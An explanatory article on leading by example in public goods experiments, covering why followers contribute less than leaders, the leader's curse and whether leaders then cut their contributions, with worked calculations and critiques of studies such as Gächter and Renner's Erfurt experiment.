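# Why followers give less than leaders in cooperation experiments, and whether leaders then give up

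## The game, the leader's position and three ways to measure the leader's loss

In experimental economics, leading by example means contributing to a shared project before anyone else, in view of the others and with no power to command, reward or punish them. Economists study it with the public goods game, in which each player keeps tokens or puts them in a common pot that pays everyone, so that giving helps the group but costs the giver. The leader contributes first, and the followers contribute after seeing the leader's choice. Followers tend to give more when the leader gives more, but on average they give less than the leader, who ends up with less money than they do. Researchers broadly agree on this but disagree about what leaders do next. Some report that leaders give less over the rounds because followers undercut them, while data pooled from many experiments show leaders cutting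 back no faster than followers. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) face a related problem when one of them forgoes or delays training or releasing a model for safety, to its own disadvantage, because its rivals may either match its restraint or exploit it.

### The game without a leader

A typical version comes from the economists Gächter and Renner (2014), in *Leaders as Role Models for the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*. Four players each start a round with 20 tokens and decide how many to put in the pot. Every token in the pot brings each of the four players 0.4 tokens, the giver included. If g is a player's own contribution and G is the sum of all four contributions, the player earns

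earnings = 20 − g + 0.4 × G

The 0.4 is the return per token, which the literature calls the "marginal per capita return".

A player who puts in one token gets 0.4 back, and so ends up 0.6 poorer than by keeping it. That holds whatever the other three do, so a selfish player gives nothing, even when expecting everyone else to be generous. But the group gains from each token, because all four players get 0.4, or 1.6 in total. If nobody gives, each player earns 20. If all four give everything, the pot holds 80 tokens and each player earns 32. Players are tempted to hold back while the others give, because a lone free rider (a player who gives nothing and still draws on the pot) among three full contributors earns 44, while the contributors earn 24 each. A lone contributor who gives all 20 tokens earns 8, while the others earn 28 each.

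More generally, with N players, a starting sum of e tokens each and a return of q per token, a player who gives g tokens when the group gives G in total earns e − g + qG. This is a dilemma when 1 > q > 1/N, as Eisenkopf and Kölpin (2023) state in *Leading-by-example*, a meta-analysis that pools the raw data of earlier experiments. Each token put in the pot then returns less than a token to the person who gave it, because q is below 1, but more than a token to the group as a whole, because q is above 1/N. The number of tokens only sets the scale. Rivas and Sutter (2008), in *The dos and don'ts of leadership in sequential public goods experiments*, used four players and a return of 0.4 but handed out 25 tokens, so players earned 25 each if nobody gave and 40 each if everyone gave everything.

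### One player moves first

The no-leader game is the ordinary version and serves as the comparison. All four players decide at once, without knowing what the others are doing. The leader game changes only the order of moves, and the earnings formula stays the same for all four players. One player contributes first and cannot take the contribution back. The other three see the amount and then decide at the same time, so each follower knows what the leader gave but has to guess what the other two followers will give.

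Gächter and Renner drew the leader at random and kept everyone anonymous to measure the effect of the example alone, without the influence of status, charisma or better information. Their instructions never used the word "leader" and referred only to the participant who decides first. The random draw also made it easier to separate the effect of the position from the character of the people who would choose it, since people who volunteer to go first may differ from those who do not.

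The new order of moves should make no difference if all players are selfish. The standard argument is backward induction, which starts from the last decision. A selfish follower loses 0.6 on every token given, whatever the leader did, and so gives nothing. A selfish leader foresees this and gives nothing either. If the game runs for a known number of rounds, the same reasoning applies to the final round, then to the one before it, and so on back to the first. Leading can therefore raise contributions only if some followers care about more than their own earnings. For instance, they may be conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more or when they expect others to.

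Once such followers exist, the leader's position differs from everyone else's. *Pre-Election Communication in Public Good Games with Endogenous Leaders* (Bruttel, Eisenkopf and Nithammer, 2024) describes leading by example as turning a symmetric dilemma into an asymmetric one. The leader has to commit tokens based on a guess about what the followers will do, while the followers can see the leader's choice before committing their own.

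Suppose the leader gives all 20 tokens and each of the three followers gives 15.8. That is 79% of the leader's contribution, the average that Eichenseer (2023) calculated in *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments*. The pot then holds 20 + 3 × 15.8 = 67.4 tokens, and each player receives 0.4 × 67.4 = 26.96. The leader kept nothing and so earns 26.96. Each follower kept 4.2 tokens and earns 31.16, which is 4.2 more than the leader.

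### Less than whom?

Whether this leader has lost anything depends on the comparison, and writers on the subject do not always say which one they mean.

**Compared with the followers**, the leader earns 4.2 tokens less. All four players receive the same amount from the pot, so their earnings differ only by what they kept, and the leader's shortfall equals the extra amount the leader contributed. Gächter and Renner call this gap the leader's curse. It appears whenever followers give less than the leader, and it does not show whether leading was a good decision.

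The leader's loss **against an average player in the no-leader game** depends on how well groups do without a leader. When such a group gives c tokens per head, its average member earns 20 + 0.6c, so the leader's 26.96 corresponds to c = 11.6. If no-leader groups average 8 tokens, their members earn 24.8 and the leader earns more than they do. If they average 14, their members earn 28.4 and the leader would have done better in a group without a leader. Eisenkopf and Kölpin note that leaders may earn less than they would in a group without a leader, and list this separately from the risk of earning less than their followers. To measure this loss, an experimenter needs a second set of people playing the no-leader game under otherwise identical conditions.

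**Against giving nothing**, we compare the leader's earnings with what the same leader would have earned with the same followers by keeping all 20 tokens. If the followers would then have kept theirs too, everyone would have earned 20, and the leader gained 6.96 by leading. Of the three comparisons, this is the one that matters to a leader who wants to make money and is deciding how much to give. It is also the hardest to observe, because a leader can't give 20 tokens and give none in the same round. Researchers have to infer what the leader would have earned by giving nothing from how followers respond to leaders who give different amounts.

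### Break-even matching

How much do followers have to give before leading pays? Suppose each follower gives a fraction m of the leader's contribution, and nothing if the leader gives nothing. A leader who gives x tokens then brings the pot to x + (N − 1)mx. Out of each token, the leader loses 1 − q after getting back the return on it. The N − 1 followers add m tokens each in response, and the leader receives q on every one of those. The leader's earnings are

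e + x × [q(N − 1)m − (1 − q)]

The leader breaks even when the bracket is zero, which happens at

m = (1 − q) / (q(N − 1))

With four players and a return of 0.4, the break-even ratio is 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5, so the leader profits from every token contributed if followers give more than half of what the leader gives. At 79%, the profit is 0.348 per token, or 6.96 for the 20 tokens in the example. A leader can therefore earn less than every follower and still gain by leading. The leader can also gain when one follower gives nothing. If the other two match the leader's 20 tokens, the leader earns 24 and the free rider earns 44. If two followers give nothing and the third gives 20, the leader earns 16, less than the 20 from keeping the tokens.

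Break-even matching is below 1 in every game of this kind, because giving helps the group only when qN is greater than 1, which is equivalent to (1 − q) being smaller than q(N − 1). Followers can therefore always give somewhat less than the leader without making the leader worse off for having given. How much less depends on the design. Eisenkopf and Kölpin (2021) list the group size and return per token for 14 studies in *Leading-by-Example*, the working-paper version of their meta-analysis, and the formula gives break-even matching for each study from these two values.

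| Players per group | Return per token | Number of studies | Break-even matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 6 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.80 |

One study used groups of three and groups of six, so it appears in two rows. The table omits two other studies, one in which players had unequal returns and one built around a shared harm. In most of the designs, the leader breaks even if followers give half of what the leader gives. In the two six-player designs, followers need to give only a fifth as much as the leader when the return is 0.5, but four fifths as much when it is 0.2.

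The derivation depends on the assumption that followers give nothing when the leader gives nothing, but real followers might give something anyway. Suppose each follower gives 8 tokens regardless and adds 0.39 for each token from the leader. When the leader gives 20, each follower gives 15.8, as before, and the leader again earns 26.96. But a leader who gave nothing would keep 20 tokens and collect 0.4 × 24 = 9.6 from the pot, earning 29.6. Giving 20 therefore leaves the leader 2.64 tokens worse off, even though the matching rate is still 79%. Leading pays only if the response slope, the extra amount followers give for each extra token from the leader, exceeds 0.5. The matching rate, which is the followers' average contribution divided by the leader's, equals the slope only when followers start from zero, so a high matching rate by itself does not establish that leading pays.

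A leader also has to believe, before contributing, that others will respond. In *Imitation and the Incentive to Contribute Early in a Sequential Public Good Game*, Cartwright and Patel (2010) model players who contribute one after another. In their model, players early enough in the sequence want to contribute if they think imitation is likely enough, because they expect their own contribution to raise the total significantly.

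Leaders may also dislike earning less than others. Eisenkopf and Kölpin's model includes this dislike by putting a weight α on each token by which the others are ahead on average. When α is zero, their condition for a leader to give reduces to the break-even formula above. As α rises, followers must give more before the leader is willing to give. In the worked example, the leader earns 6.96 tokens more than the 20 that everyone would earn if the leader gave nothing, but ends up 4.2 behind the followers. The leader therefore prefers to give as long as α is below about 1.66.

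### Withdrawal and the general decline

Most of these experiments repeat the game for 10 to 20 rounds, often with the same people in each group, and contributions usually fall over the rounds even when nobody leads. Rivas and Sutter describe a "typical downward trend" in their no-leader groups, and Gächter and Renner expected one in theirs based on earlier work. A leader who gives less as the game goes on may simply be showing the same decline.

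Withdrawal is the narrower case in which a leader gives less over the rounds in response to followers who give less than the leader. Suppose leaders give 14 tokens on average in round one and 8 in round ten. If players in the no-leader game fall from 12 to 6 over the same rounds, both groups have dropped by 6 tokens, and the general decline could account for all of the leaders' drop. If the no-leader players fall only from 12 to 10, the leaders have dropped by 4 tokens more, and withdrawal could explain the difference. So could the approaching end of the game, since a leader who gives early to keep followers giving later has less to gain as fewer rounds remain. Also, a leader who starts at 20 tokens can only stay there or give less.

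Comparing leaders with their own followers can hide a leader's withdrawal, because followers copy the leader. Suppose followers always give 75% of the leader's contribution, and a leader who resents this cuts from 16 tokens to 8. The followers then drop from 12 to 6. Both contributions have halved, even though the followers were only copying the leader's withdrawal, so equal rates of decline don't rule withdrawal out. A steeper fall among leaders would suggest withdrawal, though not conclusively. Stronger evidence would come from comparing leaders who gave the same amount in a round, to see whether those whose followers fell further short cut back more in the next.

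Even clear evidence that leaders give up would not show why they do. A leader who learns that followers add only 0.3 tokens for each token the leader contributes is losing money by leading, and stops for the same reason that a selfish player never contributes. That reason doesn't apply to the leader in the worked example, who would lose 6.96 tokens by cutting contributions to zero, in order to avoid ending up 4.2 tokens behind the followers.

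## Why followers give less: experiments that record each person's response to others

If followers give 79% of the leader's contribution on average, some may match the leader exactly while others keep everything, or all of them may hold back a little. These cases are hard to distinguish in an ordinary leader game, because each follower responds to only one contribution per round and may also be reacting to earlier rounds. Economists address this with the strategy method, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1967. Participants state in advance what they would do in every possible situation, and the experimenter carries out their choice for the one that arises.

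### Asking for the whole schedule

In *Are people conditionally cooperative*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) applied the method to the four-player game described above. The participants were 44 first-year students at the University of Zurich, none of them studying economics. Each student made two decisions. One was an ordinary contribution, chosen without knowing what the others would give. For the other, the student filled in a 21-line table with the amount he or she would give for each average contribution of the other three players, from 0 to 20 tokens.

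A die roll then picked one member of each group. That person's table determined their contribution, while the other three gave their ordinary contributions. Suppose those three gave 4, 6 and 8 tokens, an average of 6. If the fourth person had entered 5 next to an average of 6, they gave 5, and the pot held 23 tokens. Any line of the table could cost a student real money, so students had a reason to take every line seriously. They also knew they would play only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation or by encouraging the others to give more later.

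The person whose table counts is in much the same position as a follower, because he or she decides last and knows what the others gave. A selfish person would enter 0 on all 21 lines, and 13 of the 44 students (30%) did so. Another 22 students (50%) were conditional cooperators, whose entries rose with the others' average contribution. Only four of these matched that average exactly on every line, and just 11.9% of the conditional cooperators' entries were above it. Fischbacher and colleagues call this "conditional cooperation with a self-serving bias", meaning that people give more when others give more but tend to give somewhat less than the others do.

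Six students (14%) had hump-shaped schedules. They came close to matching the others up to about 10 tokens, then gave less and less as the others gave more. A leader with only followers like these would get more from them by giving 10 tokens than by giving 20. The remaining three students fitted none of these patterns.

Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, repeated the exercise with 140 students from two universities in Zurich. They classified 55% as conditional cooperators, 23% as free riders and 12% as having hump-shaped schedules, and could not classify the other 10%. Later work has found similar shares. In *The Role of the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2021), a brain-stimulation study, 53.6% of the control group were conditional cooperators and 21.4% were free riders.

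Fischbacher and Gächter also fitted a straight line to the schedules of all their participants:

own contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × average contribution of the others

The average person gives 5.2 tokens when the others give 10, and 9.5 when they give 20. The average person gives less than the others except when the others give less than about 1.7 tokens.

Leaders would not profit from giving at a response slope of 0.425, because this game requires a slope above 0.5. But the schedules seem to understate how much real followers give, since 9.5 tokens is only 47% of 20, far less than the 79% that followers give in leader games. One likely reason is that most leader games run for many rounds with the same people, so a follower who gives now may keep the group giving later. The schedules also record responses to the average contribution of three other players, while a follower responds to the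 leader's contribution and to a guess about what the other followers will give. Gächter and Renner found that this guess depends partly on the leader. The schedules are therefore better evidence of why followers give less than of how much less they give, and the slope that leaders face has to be estimated from leader games.

### Free riding and shading

Suppose again that the leader gives 20 tokens and the average follower gives 15.8. The table shows three made-up populations of 100 followers with this average.

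| Followers who give nothing | What each of the others gives | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 20 | 15.8 |
| 0 | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| 10 | 17.6 | 15.8 |

In the top row, free riders create the whole gap and everyone else matches the leader. The middle row has no free riders, but all 100 followers shade their giving, meaning they give somewhat less than the leader. The bottom row combines free riding with shading. All three populations have a matching rate of 79%. If each follower's giving is proportional to the leader's, the three populations also have the same response slope.

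Individual leaders would have very different experiences in the two populations, though. Where everyone shades, every leader earns 26.96 tokens, as in the earlier example. In the population of 21 free riders and 79 perfect matchers, leaders who each get three followers at random also earn 26.96 on average, but their earnings vary. About 49% get three matchers and have nothing to resent, and everyone in their groups earns 32. Another 39% get one free rider and earn 24. The remaining 11% get two or three free riders and earn 16 or 8, so they lose money by leading.

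The figures from Fischbacher and Gächter allow a rough estimate of how much of the shortfall comes from free riders and how much from people who give something but don't fully match the others. If the 23% who were free riders gave nothing and everyone else matched the others perfectly, the average slope would be 0.77. The actual slope was 0.425, which is 0.575 below perfect matching. Free riders therefore account for 0.23 of the 0.575, or about two fifths. The other three fifths come from people who do give something, mostly conditional cooperators with a self-serving bias and people with hump-shaped schedules.

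People also give slightly less than they expect others to give when they decide round by round instead of filling in a table. *Selfish-biased conditional cooperation* (Neugebauer, Perote and colleagues, 2009) reports a no-leader game played in Bari by 36 people in fixed groups of three. Each player received 50 units in each of ten rounds, and the return per unit contributed was 0.5. In every round, players also guessed how much their two partners would give in total, and they earned extra money for accurate guesses. Half of the participants received feedback after each round, and the other half received none until the end.

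In each half of the experiment, 14 of the 18 participants gave less on average than they expected their partners to give. The average shortfall was 8% of the 50 units among those with feedback and 10% among those without it. Neugebauer and colleagues say these players try to "cheap ride", since they contribute but want to contribute less than the others.

The members of a group can't all give less than one another, so many of these players overestimated what their partners would give. They kept doing so throughout the ten rounds, even with feedback. Followers in a leader game already know what the leader gave, so they can be sure of giving less.

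### How shading leads to decline

Shading, or giving slightly less than others gave, can explain both why contributions are low and why they fall over the rounds. If people give slightly less than others recently gave, they lower the amount that others will respond to next. Fischbacher and colleagues suggested in 2001 that this would make contributions "spiral downwards".

Fischbacher and Gächter tested the idea by having their 140 students play ten rounds of the no-leader game as well as fill in the tables. They reshuffled the groups after every round and asked the students in each round what they expected the others to give. The trend line for contributions fell from 7.7 tokens in the first round to 2.0 in the tenth. Expectations fell too, so people may have cut their contributions only because they became more pessimistic.

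Fischbacher and Gächter simulated the ten rounds under different assumptions to separate the two explanations. They first estimated how the students had updated their expectations, and found that a student's new expectation was close to a weighted average of what the others had just given (weight 0.415) and the student's previous expectation (0.569). The simulated players updated their expectations the same way. When these players gave exactly what they expected from others, contributions stayed roughly stable. When they gave according to a mixture of the students' actual schedules and their expectations, contributions fell much as they had in the laboratory. Pessimism was therefore a consequence of the decline and did not cause it by itself.

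Contributions declined even without free riders. When Fischbacher and Gächter gave every simulated player the same average schedule, contributions fell at nearly the same pace as in the laboratory until the last few rounds, when they levelled off in the simulation but kept falling in the laboratory.

The Bari experiment supports the same conclusion. Participants with feedback began by giving 35% of their units, close to the 39% given by those without it. Over the ten rounds, those with feedback gave 24% on average and those without it gave 41%, and contributions declined only in the groups with feedback. This also counts against the idea that people give early on merely to keep their partners giving, because players without feedback gave more even though they could not influence one another. However, the sample was small, with only six groups receiving feedback.

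In a leader game, whether the spiral starts depends on the leader. The table shows a hypothetical example in which followers always give 79% of what the leader gives. Both leaders give 20 tokens in the first round. The copying leader then gives whatever the average follower gave in the previous round, while the firm leader keeps giving 20.

| Round | Copying leader gives | Each follower gives | Firm leader gives | Each follower gives |
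|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 15.8 | 20 | 15.8 |
| 2 | 15.8 | 12.5 | 20 | 15.8 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 9.9 | 20 | 15.8 |
| 5 | 7.8 | 6.2 | 20 | 15.8 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 20 | 15.8 |

The copying leader's contribution shrinks by 21% each round and reaches 2.4 tokens in round ten. Followers give 79% of what their leader gives, whether that leader is firm or copies them. Contributions collapse only because the copying leader keeps matching the followers' lower amounts.

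In the four-player game, the copying leader earns 230 tokens over the ten rounds and the firm leader earns 269.6. But the copying leader finishes only 18 tokens behind each follower, compared with 42 for the firm leader. Copying therefore lowers the leader's earnings by about 40 tokens and narrows the gap by 24. A leader might still copy if they dislike being behind strongly enough, or feel that matching the followers is only fair. A leader who is a conditional cooperator with a self-serving bias would give less than the followers had given, and contributions would fall even faster.

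When groups stay together, the decline in giving also depends on the mix of followers. In the population of 21 free riders and 79 perfect matchers, 49% of copying leaders have three matchers and keep giving 20 tokens. Leaders with one free rider see their followers give an average of two thirds of what they gave themselves, and by round ten these leaders give only 0.5 tokens. Leaders with more free riders give almost nothing by then. The average leader gives about 10 tokens in round ten, compared with 2.4 when all followers shade equally, although followers in both populations gave an average of 79% in round one. Equal shading reduces giving more because it affects every group. This difference had little chance to show up in Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment, because they reshuffled the groups every round and most players would have met free riders sooner or later.

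Gürerk, Lauer and Scheuermann (2018), in *Leadership with Individual Rewards and Punishments*, describe the same cycle in leader games, with followers giving less than the leader and the leader then giving less in the next round. Experiments that follow leaders from round to round can test how closely real leaders resemble the copying leader.

### Do people become less cooperative with experience?

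The explanation so far assumes that people keep the same schedule and that only the amounts they respond to change. If people also learned with experience to give less in response to the same amount, followers would fall further behind the leader even if the leader kept giving as much as before.

Fischbacher and Gächter could check whether watching contributions fall made people less willing to cooperate, because half of their sessions began with the tables and half with the ten rounds. If it did, students who filled in the tables after the rounds should have promised less, but neither the slopes of the schedules nor the average amounts differed detectably between the two halves. In the 2001 experiment, students filled in a second, hypothetical table at the end and gave almost the same answers, although they had played only one round in between.

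This evidence is reassuring, but the 2009 comparison is between two different groups of about 70 people, not the same people before and after, so it could miss a modest change. There are also signs that behaviour changed even if the tables did not. Over the ten rounds, students gave an amount between what their own table specified and what they expected others to give. The table's weight rose from 0.385 in the first five rounds to 0.614 in the last five, while the expectation's weight fell from 0.582 to 0.376. Since most people's tables were below full matching, the students were in effect giving less for the same expectation as the game went on. Fischbacher and Gächter suggest that people may have given more at first to encourage others to contribute.

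### Are conditional cooperators just confused?

A more basic objection is that many of these people may not be cooperating deliberately. Some players don't work out that they would earn the most in any single round by keeping all 20 tokens. If they don't know what to do, they might take the others' contributions as guidance and give more when the others give more. Their schedules would then look just like those of conditional cooperators.

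Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, tested this by having people play with computers. Nobody benefits when a computer receives tokens, so a person who gives out of fairness or concern for others has no reason to contribute. Participants still fell into the same types as they do with human partners, and about half looked like conditional cooperators. Burton-Chellew and colleagues concluded that differences in how well people understand the game could look like differences in generosity.

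Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, disagreed. They made participants answer every question in a quiz about the game correctly before playing. Afterwards, they told participants that the others had given 30 units and asked how much someone who wanted to maximise their own benefit should give. At most 4% misunderstood the game by this measure. Wang and colleagues argue that people give to other humans mainly because of social preferences, such as a concern for fairness, and suggest that people who give to computers may be following a social norm out of habit.

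Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, pointed out that the same participants did much worse on a different question. In the second of Wang and colleagues' two experiments, 74% answered incorrectly when asked whether the contribution that earns a player the most in a round depends on what the others give. The correct answer is no. Strømland and colleagues think that some people know they should give nothing when the others' contributions are fixed, but wrongly believe that their own choice can influence what the others give in that round. They also cite an earlier study of 2,042 people by Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström, in which about 40% gave the wrong answer to a question like the one about the 30 units. The mix of types among these confused participants differed from the mix among the rest.

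Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), who both worked on that earlier study, also noted in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group that received the usual, shorter instructions. Wang and colleagues therefore couldn't show that better instructions had removed the confusion. Participants in Wang and colleagues' experiment also gave substantial amounts to computers. Wang and colleagues replied to Strømland and colleagues that experimenters should try to minimise confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation.

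A more direct test of confusion is to explain to some participants which strategies maximise individual income and group income, and see whether they behave differently from the rest. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023) did this in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*. The explanation had no statistically significant effect on people's schedules, or on their contributions and expectations in a repeated game. If confusion were the main reason for conditional cooperation, removing it should have made a visible difference. This seems stronger evidence than asking people whether they understood the task. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* (2024), only 2.8% of participants said that they had not fully understood the task, but people who misread the rules may not realise that they have.

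The confusion account has better support as an explanation of the decline. Its proponents argue that players start out mistaken and learn from their earnings that they make more by keeping their tokens. The Bari experiment can't rule this out, because players who received feedback learned both what their partners had given and what they themselves had earned, and either could have caused the decline. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* (2022) describes an experiment that separated the two. Contributions fell most when players could see their own earnings, whether or not they also saw what others had contributed. More than half of the participants said they were trying to make as much money as possible for themselves. Burton-Chellew and West reached a similar conclusion in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate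 of decline in cooperation*, using data on 237 published games. However, *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) compared the standard game with a version in which players had limited information, and found that simple learning could not reproduce the pattern of contributions that researchers usually attribute to conditional cooperators.

Some apparent conditional cooperators are probably confused and others are not, but the experiments give different proportions. In a leader game, a confused follower who imitates the leader but holds back a little creates the same first-round gap as a follower who understands the game and wants to come out slightly ahead. The two should behave differently in later rounds. A follower who learns from earnings will find that keeping tokens earns more in each round, so the matching rate should fall over time even if the leader keeps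 giving 20.

Leaders are right to believe that their contribution influences others within the round, whereas players in the no-leader game who believe this are mistaken. Leaders who learn from their earnings should therefore keep giving as long as the response slope stays above the break-even value of 0.5. Learning could explain a cutback before the slope falls to that value only if leaders copy whoever earned the most, since that is always a follower who gave less than they did.

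## The Erfurt experiment: leaders earn less and scale back

The claim that leaders give up because followers contribute less comes mainly from one experiment that Simon Gächter and Elke Renner ran at the University of Erfurt in Germany. They described it in a 2014 working paper and published a revised version in 2018. The experiment used the four-player game described above.

The participants were 96 undergraduates, split into 12 groups of four with a leader and 12 without. Groups stayed together for ten rounds, and the leader was drawn at random and kept the position throughout. After each round, all four players saw the leader's contribution, the group's total and their own earnings. Leaders could therefore work out their followers' average contribution, but not whether one follower was free riding or all three were holding back a little.

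Gächter and Renner also paid players to predict one another's contributions, which they say no earlier experiment on leading by example had done. The leader estimated what the three followers would give on average. Each follower saw the leader's contribution and then estimated the average contribution of the other two followers. An estimate within half a token of the truth earned 20 points, as much as keeping all 20 tokens. A worse estimate earned 10 points divided by the error, so an estimate that was off by two tokens earned 5 points. The estimates record what leaders expected when they decided to give less.

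### What the leaders earned

Followers gave 1.63 tokens less than their leader on average. They also gave 0.77 tokens less than they expected the other followers to give, which is the self-serving bias again. Groups with a leader averaged 9.64 tokens per player, compared with 10.24 in groups without one. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.603); chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 60% of the time.

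Gächter and Renner did not list average earnings, but they can be calculated from the average contributions. If followers gave 1.63 less than the leader and the four players averaged 9.64, the leader gave 10.86 and each follower 9.23, a matching rate of 85%.

| Player | Average contribution | Earnings per round (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 10.86 | 24.6 |
| Follower | 9.23 | 26.2 |
| Player in the no-leader game | 10.24 | 26.1 |

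Leaders earned less than their own followers, a shortfall called the leader's curse. They also earned about 1.6 tokens less per round than players in the no-leader game. About 1.2 tokens of that loss arose because leaders gave more than their group's average. The remaining 0.4 arose because groups with a leader gave slightly less overall, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The difference in earnings was small. A point was worth 2 cents, so the average leader finished ten rounds about 33 cents behind each follower, which was less than the reward for a single accurate estimate. The experiment paid €6 on average. People can resent unfairness over small amounts, and some leaders must have lost more than the average, but the typical leader had little financial reason to be bitter.

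Leaders may still have helped in Erfurt, even though the group averages were similar. Twelve groups in each version may be too few to detect a modest benefit, and groups with leaders did give more in the pooled data. But Yu and Kocher (2020), in *Leading by example in a public goods experiment with benefit heterogeneity*, also found no clear benefit when they ran a similar ten-round game in Munich. Two players in each group received 0.4 for each token in the pot, and the other two received 0.8. Groups with a randomly drawn leader did not give significantly more than groups without one, whichever type of player led. When Yu and Kocher combined the two kinds of leader, the increase was marginally significant.

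### How followers decide what to expect

In the first round at Erfurt, leaders gave 5, 10, 12, 15 or 20 tokens. The more a leader gave, the more the followers expected from one another and the more they gave themselves. At that point they had nothing else to go on. From the second round they also knew what the others had done before, and Gächter and Renner estimated how much each piece of information counted:

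expected contribution of the other followers = 0.010 + 0.373 × leader's contribution now + 0.519 × others' average contribution last round + 0.087 × own expectation last round

Suppose the leader gives 20 tokens after a round in which the followers gave 5 and expected 5 of each other. Under the formula, their new expectation would be about 10.5. The leader's generosity raises the expectation, but the followers' memory of one another's low contributions keeps it well below 20.

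Followers then contributed 0.918 tokens more for each extra token they expected from the others. The figure was 0.887 in the no-leader game, so people acted on a given expectation in much the same way with or without a leader. Leaders mattered because they changed what followers expected. When players without a leader formed their expectations, they put a weight of 0.629 on what the others had just given and 0.329 on their own previous expectation. Watching a leader seems mostly to have replaced the influence of that previous expectation.

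Gächter and Renner conclude that a group's early history has a lasting effect, a path dependency that "the leader can hardly correct". When a leader gives little at the start, followers learn to expect little of one another, which makes the leader's later generosity less effective. The researchers suggest that the same process could explain why governments find it hard to reduce tax evasion and corruption, since people who believe that everyone else cheats may pay little attention to an honest politician.

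### A leader who recovers too late

Together, the two estimated relationships imply that in any one round after the first, an extra token from the leader raises each follower's expectation by 0.373 and so each follower's contribution by about 0.34, which is below the break-even slope of 0.5. But the followers' higher contributions also raise what they expect of each other in the next round. If the leader keeps giving the extra token, each follower eventually gives about 0.78 more, well above break-even.

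The table applies this to a leader who gives 5 tokens until the followers settle at 4.1, then gives 20 in every round after that. The last two columns compare the leader's earnings with what the leader would have earned by still giving 5.

| Round after the change | Each follower gives | Leader's gain or loss that round | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9.2 | −2.8 | −2.8 |
| Second | 12.1 | +0.6 | −2.2 |
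| Third | 13.7 | +2.6 | +0.4 |
| Fourth | 14.6 | +3.7 | +4.1 |

In the first round after switching to a contribution of 20 tokens, the leader earns 10.8 tokens less than each follower. A leader who had given 20 all along would earn only 4.2 less, because followers would be giving 15.8. The leader who switches late needs three rounds to profit from the change, so giving 20 only in rounds nine and ten of a ten-round game would lose money.

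The leader in this calculation recovers with more time. Followers make up almost half of the lost ground at once and about nine tenths within four rounds. The phrase "can hardly correct" therefore seems too strong as a general conclusion from these estimates, though it fits the last few rounds of a short game.

The calculation supports only tentative conclusions in either direction. It covers only the leader's influence through followers' expectations of each other, but followers may also respond to the leader directly. The estimates are correlations from 12 groups, in which few leaders are likely to have jumped from 5 tokens to 20. Gächter and Renner also report 432 observations for the followers' expectations, although 36 followers over nine rounds provide only 324. All 48 players would provide 432, so either the number is a misprint or the leaders' estimates are included.

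A more serious difficulty is that groups can look stuck even when nobody is reacting to the past. A group that happens to contain four generous people will start high and stay high, so its past contributions will predict later ones well even if no player pays attention to them. Gächter and Renner's groups did tend to continue as they had begun, but those with a leader were, if anything, less tied to their starting point. A group's average in the first round accounted for 70% of the variation in later averages without a leader and 44% with one, and the correlation with a leader just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056).

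### High and low paths in Honduran villages

A much larger experiment also found that people continued roughly as they began. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu, 2025) reports on 2,591 adults from 134 villages in western Honduras, who played ten rounds in fixed, anonymous groups of five. Each player received 12 lempiras per round, and the experimenters doubled the pot and divided it equally, so each lempira contributed returned 0.4 lempiras to every member, the same rate as at Erfurt. The stakes were far higher relative to income than at Erfurt, as players took home between 98 and 290 lempiras in a region where a typical day's cash income is about 50.

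These groups had no leader, so the experiment can show whether early giving lasts but not whether a leader can change it.

Average contributions fell only slightly, from just over 7 lempiras to about 6, but individual contributions became more spread out. The number of people giving nothing rose from 165 to 224, while the number giving everything stayed roughly the same. Papamichalis and colleagues classed 1,527 people as high contributors in round one, and 69% of them were still high in round ten. Of the 1,064 who began low, only 18% finished high. Dropping out of the high group was therefore more common than rising into it, which fits Gächter and Renner's warning that lost cooperation is hard to restore.

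Whole villages also showed a threshold. Papamichalis and colleagues estimate that a village had an even chance of finishing high when about 60% of its players gave more than 5.75 lempiras in the first round. Above that share, its chances rose steeply.

However, their data also contain a pattern that is hard to reconcile with two separate paths. People who gave less than 5.75 lempiras tended to give more in the next round, and people who gave more than that tended to give less. Papamichalis and colleagues call this amount a "tipping point", but people on either side of a tipping point should move away from it, and here they moved towards it. A simpler account would explain both findings. If each villager has a fairly stable habit of giving and departs from it at random, unusually high or low contributions will usually be followed by more ordinary ones, and generous villagers will still end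 up giving more than stingy ones. Papamichalis and colleagues found that most of the variation they couldn't otherwise explain was between individuals and little of it was between villages, as this account would predict.

The evidence on whether villagers reacted to one another depends on the statistical model. In one model, the rest of the group's giving in the previous round had no detectable effect on a player's contribution. In another, designed to isolate cause and effect, players gave about one lempira more for every extra lempira that the others had given on average. That model uses the group's giving two rounds earlier to predict its giving one round earlier. It assumes that the older contributions affect players in no other way, which would be false if players remember more than one round.

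The Honduras study therefore gives good evidence, on a larger scale than the Erfurt experiment, that people who start by giving little usually continue to give little. It is weaker evidence that their groups keep them from giving more, and Papamichalis and colleagues themselves suggest experiments that would randomly vary people's early surroundings.

### Did leaders cut back because they felt exploited?

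Gächter and Renner write that leaders "apparently" ease the bad feeling of being "suckered" by withdrawing their contributions over time. By the end of the paper, they have dropped the "apparently" and write that leaders reduce their contributions "as a consequence" of being the sucker. The paper shows that leaders earned less than followers and gave less as the game went on, but nobody asked the leaders how they felt, so the claim that resentment connects the two is a guess.

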